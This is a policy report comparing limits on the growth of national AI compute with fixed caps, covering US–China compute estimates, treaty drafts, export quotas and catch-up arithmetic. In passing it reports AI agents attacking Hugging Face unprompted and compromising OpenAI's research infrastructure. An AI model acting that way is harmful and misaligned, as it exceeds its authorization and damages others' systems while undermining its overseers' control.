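# Limits on the growth of national AI compute compared with fixed caps on its stock

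## What is national AI compute, and how unequal is it?

National AI compute is the computing power a country can use to train and run artificial intelligence. It consists of specialized chips in data centers, most of them owned by private companies. States that wanted to slow AI down could agree to limit how much compute each may hold, or how much each may add in a year. Either limit would affect a country differently depending on how much compute it already had. The United States and China matter most here, and in late 2026 the United States has roughly five to nine times as much AI compute as China, depending on who is counting and what they include.

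Such limits are under discussion because people who build AI have asked for a way to slow it. On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable current models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one is needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. He thinks that even an extra year or two spent making models safe before they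 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He does not propose to halt training. The last of his three steps is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and a limit on national compute would belong in that step.

### Chips and operations

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about $34,000 at its release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips, mostly in Taiwan. Because accelerators are expensive and come from few factories, they are easier to track than code or ideas, which is much of why they appeal to people designing limits.

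The work these chips do is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of compute, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about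 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

A known weakness of H100-equivalents is that they are based on paper specifications, while a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and software. The H20, for example, has plenty of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference (running a finished model). A total in H100-equivalents is therefore a better guide to a country's capacity for training than to its capacity for other uses of its chips.

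A rule could apply to training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a single model, or to installed capacity, the performance-weighted total of all accelerators in a country on a given date. Capacity multiplied by time gives operations, but a country's capacity is only loosely related to the size of its training runs. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest known data center, Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of its peak, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about five days.

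Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. On the same assumptions, that site would take longer to complete the same run, about ten weeks. A country can therefore be far behind in installed capacity and still produce a model with as much training compute as anyone's, if it is willing to wait and its chips work together as well as their specifications suggest.

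### Stock and flow

A country's installed capacity is a stock, which is counted on a date, and the chips it installs each year are a flow, which is counted over a period. A stock can grow even while the flow shrinks. For example, if a taxi firm starts the year with 100 cars, buys 30 and scraps 10, it ends with 120. If it halves its purchases the next year and scraps another 10, the fleet still grows, to 125.

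Published growth rates mix stock and flow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the flow, measured as the computing power of chips sold each quarter, is growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

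The stock has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was therefore installed that year. If the stock at the end of 2024 was one unit, 2025 added two units and 2024 added about 0.74, leaving 0.26 from all earlier years. This ignores retired chips, as Epoch AI's own totals do, but old chips make up little of the total when growth is this fast. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in compute capacity over the most recent year at 2.6 times.

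Since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, these world rates are close to the American rates. China's rate is harder to estimate.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than either the stock or the flow. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. These are outside estimates, and companies seldom publish the actual figures. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. If these rates hold, the compute in a top run roughly doubles each year relative to the world's stock. This could continue for some time, though not forever. At 40 percent of peak speed, the world's accelerators at the end of 2025 could have completed the Grok 4 run in about nine hours.

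### American and Chinese totals

The most prominent ratio in the argument over pacing comes from Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published in October by the research group Forethought. A much lower ratio follows from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two Epoch AI estimates fall between them. The older one is a count of known computing clusters, and the newer one, in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs and production data to work out where chips ended up.

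| Estimate | Basis | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of accelerators, projected for the end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% of world | 15% of world | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Performance of chips by final location, since 2022 | 72% of world | about 10% of world | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | All AI compute, October 2026 | – | – | 9 to 1 |

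Most of the difference between the ratios of three and nine comes from how chips are weighted. CSIS counted every accelerator as one, and its author, Barath Harithas, noted that the true gap was larger because American chips are faster. Performance figures in ChinaTalk allow a rough estimate of that gap. Of the 4.6 million Chinese chips, 1.9 million were H20s or similar, each worth about 0.15 of an H100. Another 1.9 million were Huawei Ascends, worth between a third and three quarters of an H100 depending on the model. The remaining 790,000 were older Nvidia chips, the A800 (about a third of an H100) and the H800 (equal to an H100 in arithmetic performance). The Chinese total is therefore between 1.2 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If the average American chip was worth one H100, which is probably a little low, CSIS's counts imply a ratio between six and twelve.

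They were also projections made while the export rules kept changing, and the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. ChinaTalk's later tally is lower for each kind of chip: 1.5 million H20s, 1.25 million Ascends and about 240,000 of the older Nvidia models.

The harder question is which compute counts as Chinese. CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. ChinaTalk tried to include both and reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents, from four sources:

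- about 900,000 from Chinese manufacturers, mostly Huawei
- about 460,000 that Chinese customers bought legally from abroad
- about 450,000 that smugglers brought in
- about 1 million that Chinese companies use remotely, much of it in Southeast Asia

The last item is the largest and the least certain. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for the total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, although a colleague who worked backward from what Chinese models need for training and use independently reached nearly the same central figure. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher than ChinaTalk's, at 660,000 through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calls this roughly a third of China's total, which would make the total about 2 million. That is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China, which is the comparable figure because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes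 rented compute.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends heavily on whether rented compute is counted. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. If 72 percent of that is in the United States, the American stock is 14.4 million. That is about eight times the compute inside China, and about five times the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. A treaty that counted chips by location would start from the first ratio. One that counted by user would start from something nearer the second, though American customers can also rent some of the same foreign machines.

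National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute any one developer has. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Harithas argued that the total matters less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one of its labs to keep up. He thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 GPUs, but doubted it could keep up once a single model needed millions. Parrack in effect replies that the total matters more as AI improves, because compute can then do the work of both researchers and workers. But he concedes that research is hard to parallelize, and that a 3.5-fold advantage in chips might make a lab's research only 1.9 times faster.

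The table doesn't show whether the gap is widening, because the methods differ from row to row, though the later estimates are higher. Production figures are better evidence, since the ratio of the leader's stock to the trailing power's must rise if the ratio of their additions is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if China has no access to foreign memory chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than ChinaTalk had found inside China from all sources. However, Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China also gets compute from other domestic chipmakers, smuggling and whatever legal imports Washington permits, so the ratio of national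 additions is surely well below 25. I would still bet that the gap will widen without an agreement.

### Nine units and one

This report compares rules using a simple example in which the leader has 9 units of compute and the trailing power has 1. Based on figures for the end of 2025, a unit is somewhat under 2 million H100-equivalents. The report measures the gap both as a ratio, the leader's compute divided by the trailing power's, and as a difference, the leader's compute minus the trailing power's. Here the ratio is 9 and the difference is 8 units.

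Parrack supposes that China puts half of its one unit of compute into research and the United States puts in the same amount from its nine. China then has 0.5 units left for running AI in its economy and military, and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

A ratio of nine to one is at the top of the published range. If rented compute were counted as China's, China would start with closer to 2 units than 1, and any estimate of the time it needs to catch up would be shorter.

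## What forms can the limits take, and who has proposed them?

A limit can cap a stock or restrict its growth, and it can apply to installed capacity or to single training runs. Some of these rules sound alike but allow very different amounts of compute.

To state the rules exactly, let C(t) be a country's installed capacity at the start of year t. During the year the country installs new capacity A(t) and retires old capacity R(t), so

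C(t+1) = C(t) + A(t) − R(t).

### Rules for the stock

A freeze caps each country's compute stock, C(t), at its level on the day the rule starts, so C(t) ≤ C(0). The country may still replace old chips with new ones, as long as its total compute does not rise. An equal ceiling sets the same cap, K, for every country, so C(t) ≤ K. A country's headroom is K minus its current stock, so countries with less compute have more headroom.

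Under a fixed ratio, the trailing power may hold at most an agreed share of the leader's capacity, so its ceiling moves whenever the leader builds or scraps chips. The rule doesn't limit the leader, so on its own it preserves a lead and does little to slow AI.

A cap per training run forbids training any model with more than F operations, but it does not restrict how many chips a country owns. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival could train ten times as many models at once, each just under the cap.

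### Rules for growth

A percentage growth limit lets a country's capacity rise by at most a rate g each year: C(t+1) ≤ (1 + g) × C(t). If each year's allowance depends on what the country actually held the year before, as in this formula, a country that builds nothing for a year permanently loses that year's growth. If the allowance instead compounds from the baseline, so that C(t) ≤ (1 + g)^t × C(0), the country can make up the lost growth later.

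A net increment limit lets each country's compute stock grow by up to the same absolute amount, after retirements (C(t+1) − C(t) ≤ N). A gross additions limit caps only installations (A(t) ≤ G), so replacements use up part of the allowance. A country with a large stock has more old chips to replace, so a gross limit is tighter for the leader than a net limit of the same size.

The table applies each rule for one year to a leader with 9 units and a trailing power with 1. Both retire a tenth of their stock that year. The limits are only examples, and the figures are the most each side could lawfully hold, whether or not it could build that much.

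| Rule | Example | Leader's maximum | Trailing power's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | no rise | 9 | 1 |
| Equal ceiling | K = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed ratio | r = 10% | no limit | a tenth of the leader's stock |
| Percentage growth limit | g = 50% | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Net increment limit | N = 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Gross additions limit | G = 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 |

A growth limit can also apply to the largest training run. The usual version sets the same cap per run for every developer in the world and raises it on a schedule, F(t+1) = (1 + g) × F(t). Negotiators could instead base each country's starting cap on its own largest run, which would give each party a percentage growth limit.

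### Proposals to limit growth

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". That May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* described two ways the leading developers could coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organization, to limit the growth of frontier capability, rather than compute, to a certain rate per year.

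Neither statement gave a rate or a separate allowance for each country, and both were about developers. OpenAI's chief scientist returned to the subject in September 2026, and The Next Web reported the remarks under the headline *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, March 2023) proposed that the largest training run should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this comes to 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold. Nardo took the figure from a suggestion by the researcher Jaime Sevilla and modeled the proposal on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement. People could support the number while disagreeing about which policies should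 achieve it and why.

The limit for year Y follows from a short formula:

log10 F(Y) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022).

The 24 comes from Nardo's estimate that the largest runs of 2022 used about 10^24 FLOP. Nardo deliberately chose a start date, January 1, 2022, that was already more than a year in the past. If the count began on the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to delay the talks and keep building.

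Under this formula the limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nardo calculated that GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have come out in 2029 instead of 2023. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would not be allowed until the middle of 2035. The baseline matters at least as much as the growth rate. If the target were adopted today with its original baseline, it would stop frontier training for more than eight years, but with a baseline of late 2026, it would let developers use 58 percent more training compute next year than Grok 4 took.

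Nardo also tried to account for better algorithms. If a discovery cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by some factor, the formula multiplies a model's counted compute by the same factor. A model built on another inherits the first model's total. This makes the rule partly a limit on capability and much harder to calculate.

The 2026 blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* comes closest to proposing an absolute limit on the growth of installed capacity. It proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. It argues that AI systems that improve their own successors will need enormous additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit on construction would delay them considerably. Countries far behind could build more to serve their own populations. The post gives no number of gigawatts and does not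 explain how the two leading powers would divide the total. A limit on new data centers would also allow owners to put faster chips into existing ones.

Growth limits suit people who want AI development to slow down without stopping. Many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" appear to want this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they do not want a pause but would like companies to be able to pause later with a third party's support.

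### Proposals for fixed caps

Advocates of fixed caps have gone further and written treaty texts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals, including a 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a global compute cap. Under their treaty, states would regulate AI systems above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit the training, possession and use of those above 10^24. By Nardo's estimate, GPT-4 was at 28 times the upper threshold, so the treaty would have outlawed a model that was already on sale.

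The cap in this draft is fixed only between meetings of the member states, which would review it at least once a year in Geneva. Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous systems to need less and less compute as algorithms improved, which is a reason to lower the cap over time. A new international agency could also lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. People could keep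 using existing models, a major difference from the Miotti and Wasil draft.

A cap of 10^24 operations is very low by current standards. On the assumptions used earlier for Grok 4, Colossus 2 could perform that many in about 14 minutes. The draft therefore also restricts where chips can be kept. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could still break the rules, but running at 40 percent of peak, it would need about nine days to reach the monitoring threshold and two and a half years to reach the cap.

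The main provisions of the MIRI draft set no ceiling on a country's total number of monitored chips. In principle, the United States could keep its lead in installed capacity and use it to run existing models, while both countries trained new ones under the same cap. The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, since developers could otherwise keep making models more capable without using more compute. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

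None of these drafts freezes national capacity itself, but a bill introduced by New York lawmakers comes closer. PYMNTS reported that it would place a three-year moratorium on new AI data centers while regulators work out how to limit the effect on electricity and gas rates. In this report's terms, the bill would set a gross additions limit of zero, though it counts buildings instead of chips.

A cap also needs a way to end. Scher and colleagues would keep theirs until the danger has passed. They suggest that one possible condition for lifting it is that researchers have a record, over years, of solving problems in AI alignment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead recommends a fixed period. States would create a new organization at the start of the period, and at the end it would specify the conditions for going ahead safely. States could withdraw earlier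 in extraordinary circumstances. A trailing power would view a cap that held it in second place for five years very differently from one that held it there indefinitely.

### A ceiling that both countries raise

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the most elaborate recent proposal, avoids a fixed cap on compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios that AI development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

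Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all the existing ones, and move the chips into licensed data centers that each side can inspect. Companies may then train more capable models, up to a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe, before building it in 2040.

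This resembles OpenAI's proposal of May 2023, with governments in charge. It is also an equal ceiling, because the same capability limit applies to both countries. Compute itself keeps growing quickly. In the scenario, the American government pays every citizen a dividend pegged to compute, and the dividend rises with production from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

Alexander gives several reasons why the ceiling should rise within a decade or two:

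- Arms control agreements tend to collapse, so the parties should use the time they have.
- Either side might have hidden about 1.5 percent of its chips, and the project's forecasters calculate that a secret program on that scale would need more than a decade to become decisive.
- Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups train dangerous models on hardware that nobody can track.

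MIRI's researchers agree that verification gets harder as technology improves, but they would respond by restricting the research and accepting a halt that might last for decades. The disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is. If human-level systems can help solve it, as Plan A assumes, there is a good reason to build them under supervision.

Equal limits on capability do not guarantee equal power. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be nine times as large after ten years. Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. It would also make new compute reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's views, explains that if the deal broke down, each side could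 destroy what the other had built since the deal began, which would return both countries roughly to their baselines. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or the data centers might stand in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

It is less clear how the two governments would decide when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible to governments but includes no decision procedures, which makes it only half of a deal. This gap is serious because the plan's main limit depends on repeated joint decisions. A percentage written into a treaty would at least settle the matter in advance.

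One participant in the online discussion of Plan A favored a variant called "Plan A*", which reverses the priorities. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and expect algorithms to keep improving, though much more slowly for lack of chips. The participant guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years on its own, but did not specify whether the restriction would cap the stock of compute or limit its growth.

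### National shares and export quotas

The United States already limits quantities of compute through its export policy. It sets these rules unilaterally to protect its lead, so they are poor evidence of what China would accept. But they show officials and legislators choosing between several of the forms above.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) (the Chinese Communist Party) explicitly proposed national shares of compute in an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, would limit China's aggregate computing power to 10 percent of America's and let American companies sell China only chips slightly better than the best that China can make in quantity. The letter mixes stock and flow, because it describes a limit on aggregate compute but defines China's total as the sum of its domestic chip production and the chips sold into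 China, which are both flows unless added up over the years.

At Parrack's ratio of nine to one, China already has about 11 percent of America's compute, so Moolenaar's rule would block all sales. At twelve to one, it would have about 8 percent, and sales could go ahead. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put the true figure somewhere between those two ratios. They favor a similar rule with a target of about eight or nine to one, which would leave room for some exports. They also point out that the inputs are very uncertain. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If officials updated the ratio only once a year, as Moolenaar suggested, one mistake could lead them to wrongly approve or block a year's worth of orders.

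Moolenaar later moved away from a national share. His SCALE Act would allow exports of chips with up to 110 percent of the performance of the best chips China makes at scale. The performance of China's best chips is easier to observe than its total compute.

The Biden administration tried an absolute quota in its last days. Its AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, divided the world into three tiers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the framework's aims as locking other countries into American AI infrastructure and fully restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, American companies had to expand abroad to meet demand, but each new foreign site was another place from which chips could leak to China.

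Close allies faced no national cap. Most other countries could each import chips worth 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027. TPP (total processing performance), the unit used in American export rules, is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the quota came to about 50,000 H100s, or half the estimated capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The quota limited total gross additions over the three years, A(2025) + A(2026) + A(2027) ≤ 790 million TPP, so a country could use its allowance early or late. Large and small countries had the same quota, except where companies obtained special authorizations. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025.

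In January 2026, the United States replaced its near-ban on sales to China with a rule that ties China's additions to American ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), one condition for a license is that total shipments to China not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to American users. The rule covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. The rule sets a fixed ratio for flows, A(China) ≤ 0.5 × A(US), but it applies only to certain products, so American companies can install any number of newer chips without raising China's quota.

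Estimates of the quota vary. The think tank CNAS (2026) assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers, which would allow China up to 850,000. That would increase the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk found inside China by nearly half. Phillips-Robins and Tan wrote that the rule could allow as many as two million sales. The Edge Singapore reported that American officials had also discussed an absolute limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese customer, less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance wanted, and had earlier set an upper limit of one million on total shipments.

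All these quotas count chips by where they end up, which leaves out the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. American policy began to count compute by user as well as by location in November 2026. That month, the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

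### Limits on what companies do with their compute

A different group of proposals would leave total compute alone and restrict the share that goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each AI company log its workloads and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. A limit would then apply to this fraction:

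capabilities research share = compute spent on capabilities research ÷ the company's total compute.

Capabilities research includes training stronger models, generating data for them and running experiments to improve algorithms. Serving customers counts only if the results feed back into training. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not pacing itself uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities research. With pacing, that share falls to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers.

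The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version. Policymakers would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to new applications or safety work. The Next Web reported a similar shift at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the company's compute "moved rather than stopped". After agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks.

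Companies would find a share limit easier to accept than a cap, because they could keep buying chips and earning money from them. But the compute allowed for capabilities research would still grow with a company's total. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 percent would initially reduce the compute used for this research by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total then grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently has, that compute would return to its old level in about 15 months. For a longer delay, regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total too. A share limit also leaves the gap in national compute unchanged, and a country that broke the agreement could move its chips back to capabilities research without building anything.

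Almost nobody has compared growth limits with stock caps directly. Nardo defends a limit on the growth rate, MIRI defends a ceiling on training runs, and writers on export policy mostly argue about which ratio would best protect an American lead. The published proposals barely address whether a country with one unit of compute would do better under a growth limit or a cap when its rival has nine.

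## Do percentage or absolute growth limits help a trailing power catch up?

A growth limit helps a trailing power catch up if it lets both countries add the same amount of compute, but not if it lets both grow by the same percentage. An equal amount helps only if the trailing country can build a good part of it, and China might struggle to do so for the next few years. The calculations in this section are this report's own and use the same starting point of 9 units to 1, where a unit is 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

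The table shows the leader's stock and then the trailing power's under each kind of limit, assuming both countries use their full allowance. The last column also assumes that a fifth of each stock retires every year.

| Year | 50% growth limit | Net increment of 1 unit | Gross additions of 1.8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| 1 | 13.5 and 1.5 | 10 and 2 | 9 and 2.6 |
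| 3 | 30.4 and 3.4 | 12 and 4 | 9 and 4.9 |
| 5 | 68.3 and 7.6 | 14 and 6 | 9 and 6.4 |
| 10 | 519 and 57.7 | 19 and 11 | 9 and 8.1 |

### Equal percentages

Under a 50 percent limit, each country multiplies its stock by 1.5 every year, so the ratio of their stocks stays at 9. The difference between them grows by half each year, from 8 units to 12 after one year, 18 after two and about 61 after five.

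A 50 percent limit would be tight by current standards. At the recent pace of 2.6-fold a year that Epoch AI reports, the leader would go from 9 units to 68 in a little over two years instead of five. The limit would slow the trailing power equally. If both countries grew 2.6-fold a year, the trailing power would reach the leader's starting level of 9 units after 2.3 years. With a 50 percent limit it would need 5.4 years, and with a 25 percent limit almost ten. The ratio between the two countries' compute stays the same, but the trailing power is more years behind under a tighter percentage limit.

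To catch up under percentage growth, the trailing power has to grow at a higher rate than the leader. The time this takes follows from setting the two stocks equal. If R is the starting ratio, and the trailing power starts with one unit, then after T years

(1 + g_trailing)^T = R × (1 + g_leader)^T.

Dividing both sides by the leader's growth and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(R) / ln((1 + g_trailing) / (1 + g_leader)).

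If both powers grow at the same percentage rate, the trailing power never catches up, because the denominator is ln(1), which is zero. If the trailing power grows 50 percent a year and the leader 25 percent, catching up takes ln(9) / ln(1.2), or about 12 years. If the leader grows 40 percent instead, it takes about 32 years.

The starting ratio matters less than these rates, because the time needed to catch up depends on the ratio's logarithm. If the trailing country grows 50 percent a year and the leader 25 percent, a country that starts five times behind needs about 9 years to catch up. One that starts twelve times behind needs between 13 and 14, and twelve is the upper end of the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan consider likely. Raising the starting ratio from five to twelve therefore delays the date by less than five years, while letting the leader grow 40 percent a year instead of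 25 delays it by twenty.

The leader seems unlikely to grow at half the permitted rate when it has recently been growing several times faster. It might run short of electricity or money, but a trailing power could not count on that. A treaty could instead set different rates. If the trailing power could grow by 100 percent a year and the leader by 25 percent, they would reach parity in less than five years, with about 25 units each. With rates of 50 and 25 percent, each would have more than 130 units at parity, over 14 times what the leader started with. Catching up through a modest advantage in growth rates thus requires a lot of growth on both sides, which is awkward if the treaty is meant to slow AI down.

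The same formula works in the leader's favor when the trailing power can't keep up with the limit. If the leader grows 50 percent a year and the trailing power manages only 30, the ratio after five years is

9 × (1.5 / 1.3)^5 ≈ 18.

An equal percentage limit sets a maximum for both countries, so it guarantees a constant ratio only if both of them reach it.

Whether a country may carry unused growth forward matters a great deal. Suppose a parts shortage holds the trailing power to 30 percent growth a year for three years, and the leader's advantage rises from nine to one to nearly 14 to one. Once the shortage ends, the trailing power can return to nine to one if allowances compound from the baseline, but if they follow each year's actual stock, the wider gap is permanent. A country that expects a few bad years at the start should care about the carry-forward rule at least as much as about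 the percentage.

### Equal amounts, with free replacement

With a net increment limit of one unit a year, the trailing power can double its compute in the first year, while the leader can grow by 11 percent. The difference stays at 8 because both sides add the same amount. The ratio after t years is

(9 + t) / (1 + t) = 1 + 8 / (1 + t).

Most of the improvement comes early. The ratio drops from 9 to 5 in the first year and reaches 3 after three years. It then falls more slowly, to 1.9 after eight years, 1.5 after fifteen and 1.1 after 79. It never reaches 1 because the leader always has 8 more units, though 8 units matter less when both countries have many.

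A larger annual increment narrows the ratio faster, because the 8-unit gap sooner becomes small relative to the trailing power's stock. If each side adds N units a year, the ratio of the leader's stock to the trailing power's after t years is 1 + 8 / (1 + N × t), so an allowance of five units a year brings it to about 1.7 in two years. A trailing power with unlimited manufacturing capacity would therefore want a loose absolute limit.

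A limit of one unit a year is much stricter than a limit of 50 percent, so comparing them mixes the effect of slower total growth with the effect of dividing that growth differently. A fairer comparison holds total growth constant. Under the 50 percent limit, the two countries' combined stock grows from 10 units to about 76 in five years. Allowing each country a net increase of 6.6 units a year would produce the same total, but the leader would then have 42 units and the trailing power 34, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 9. In principle, negotiators could therefore agree on how much to slow AI and still have to settle almost all of the question of how to divide the growth.

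### Equal amounts, with replacements counted

Suppose a gross additions limit lets each country install 1.8 units a year, and each retires a fifth of its stock. The leader loses 1.8 of its 9 units, so its whole allowance goes on replacements and it stands still. The trailing power loses only 0.2 units and has 1.6 left for growth. In symbols,

C(t+1) = 0.8 × C(t) + 1.8.

Each country follows this equation, so subtracting one country's version from the other's removes the 1.8 and leaves

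D(t+1) = 0.8 × D(t),

where D is the difference. It shrinks by a fifth a year, to 2.6 units after five years and 0.9 after ten, which leaves the trailing power with 6.4 and then 8.1 units.

The size of the annual allowance doesn't affect how fast the difference between the two countries shrinks. It only determines the level that both countries' stocks approach, which is the allowance divided by the retirement rate. At a retirement rate of 20% a year, that level is 9 units for an allowance of 1.8 units a year and 15 for an allowance of 3. With an allowance of 1, it is 5, so the leader's stock would have to shrink.

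Retirement closes the gap because the leader's advantage consists entirely of chips it installed before the treaty. Under equal gross additions, both countries install the same amount afterward, so the remaining gap is however much of the original 8 units is still in service. Replacing those units uses up the leader's allowance under a gross limit, leaving less for growth, whereas a net limit lets the leader replace them indefinitely without using any of its allowance.

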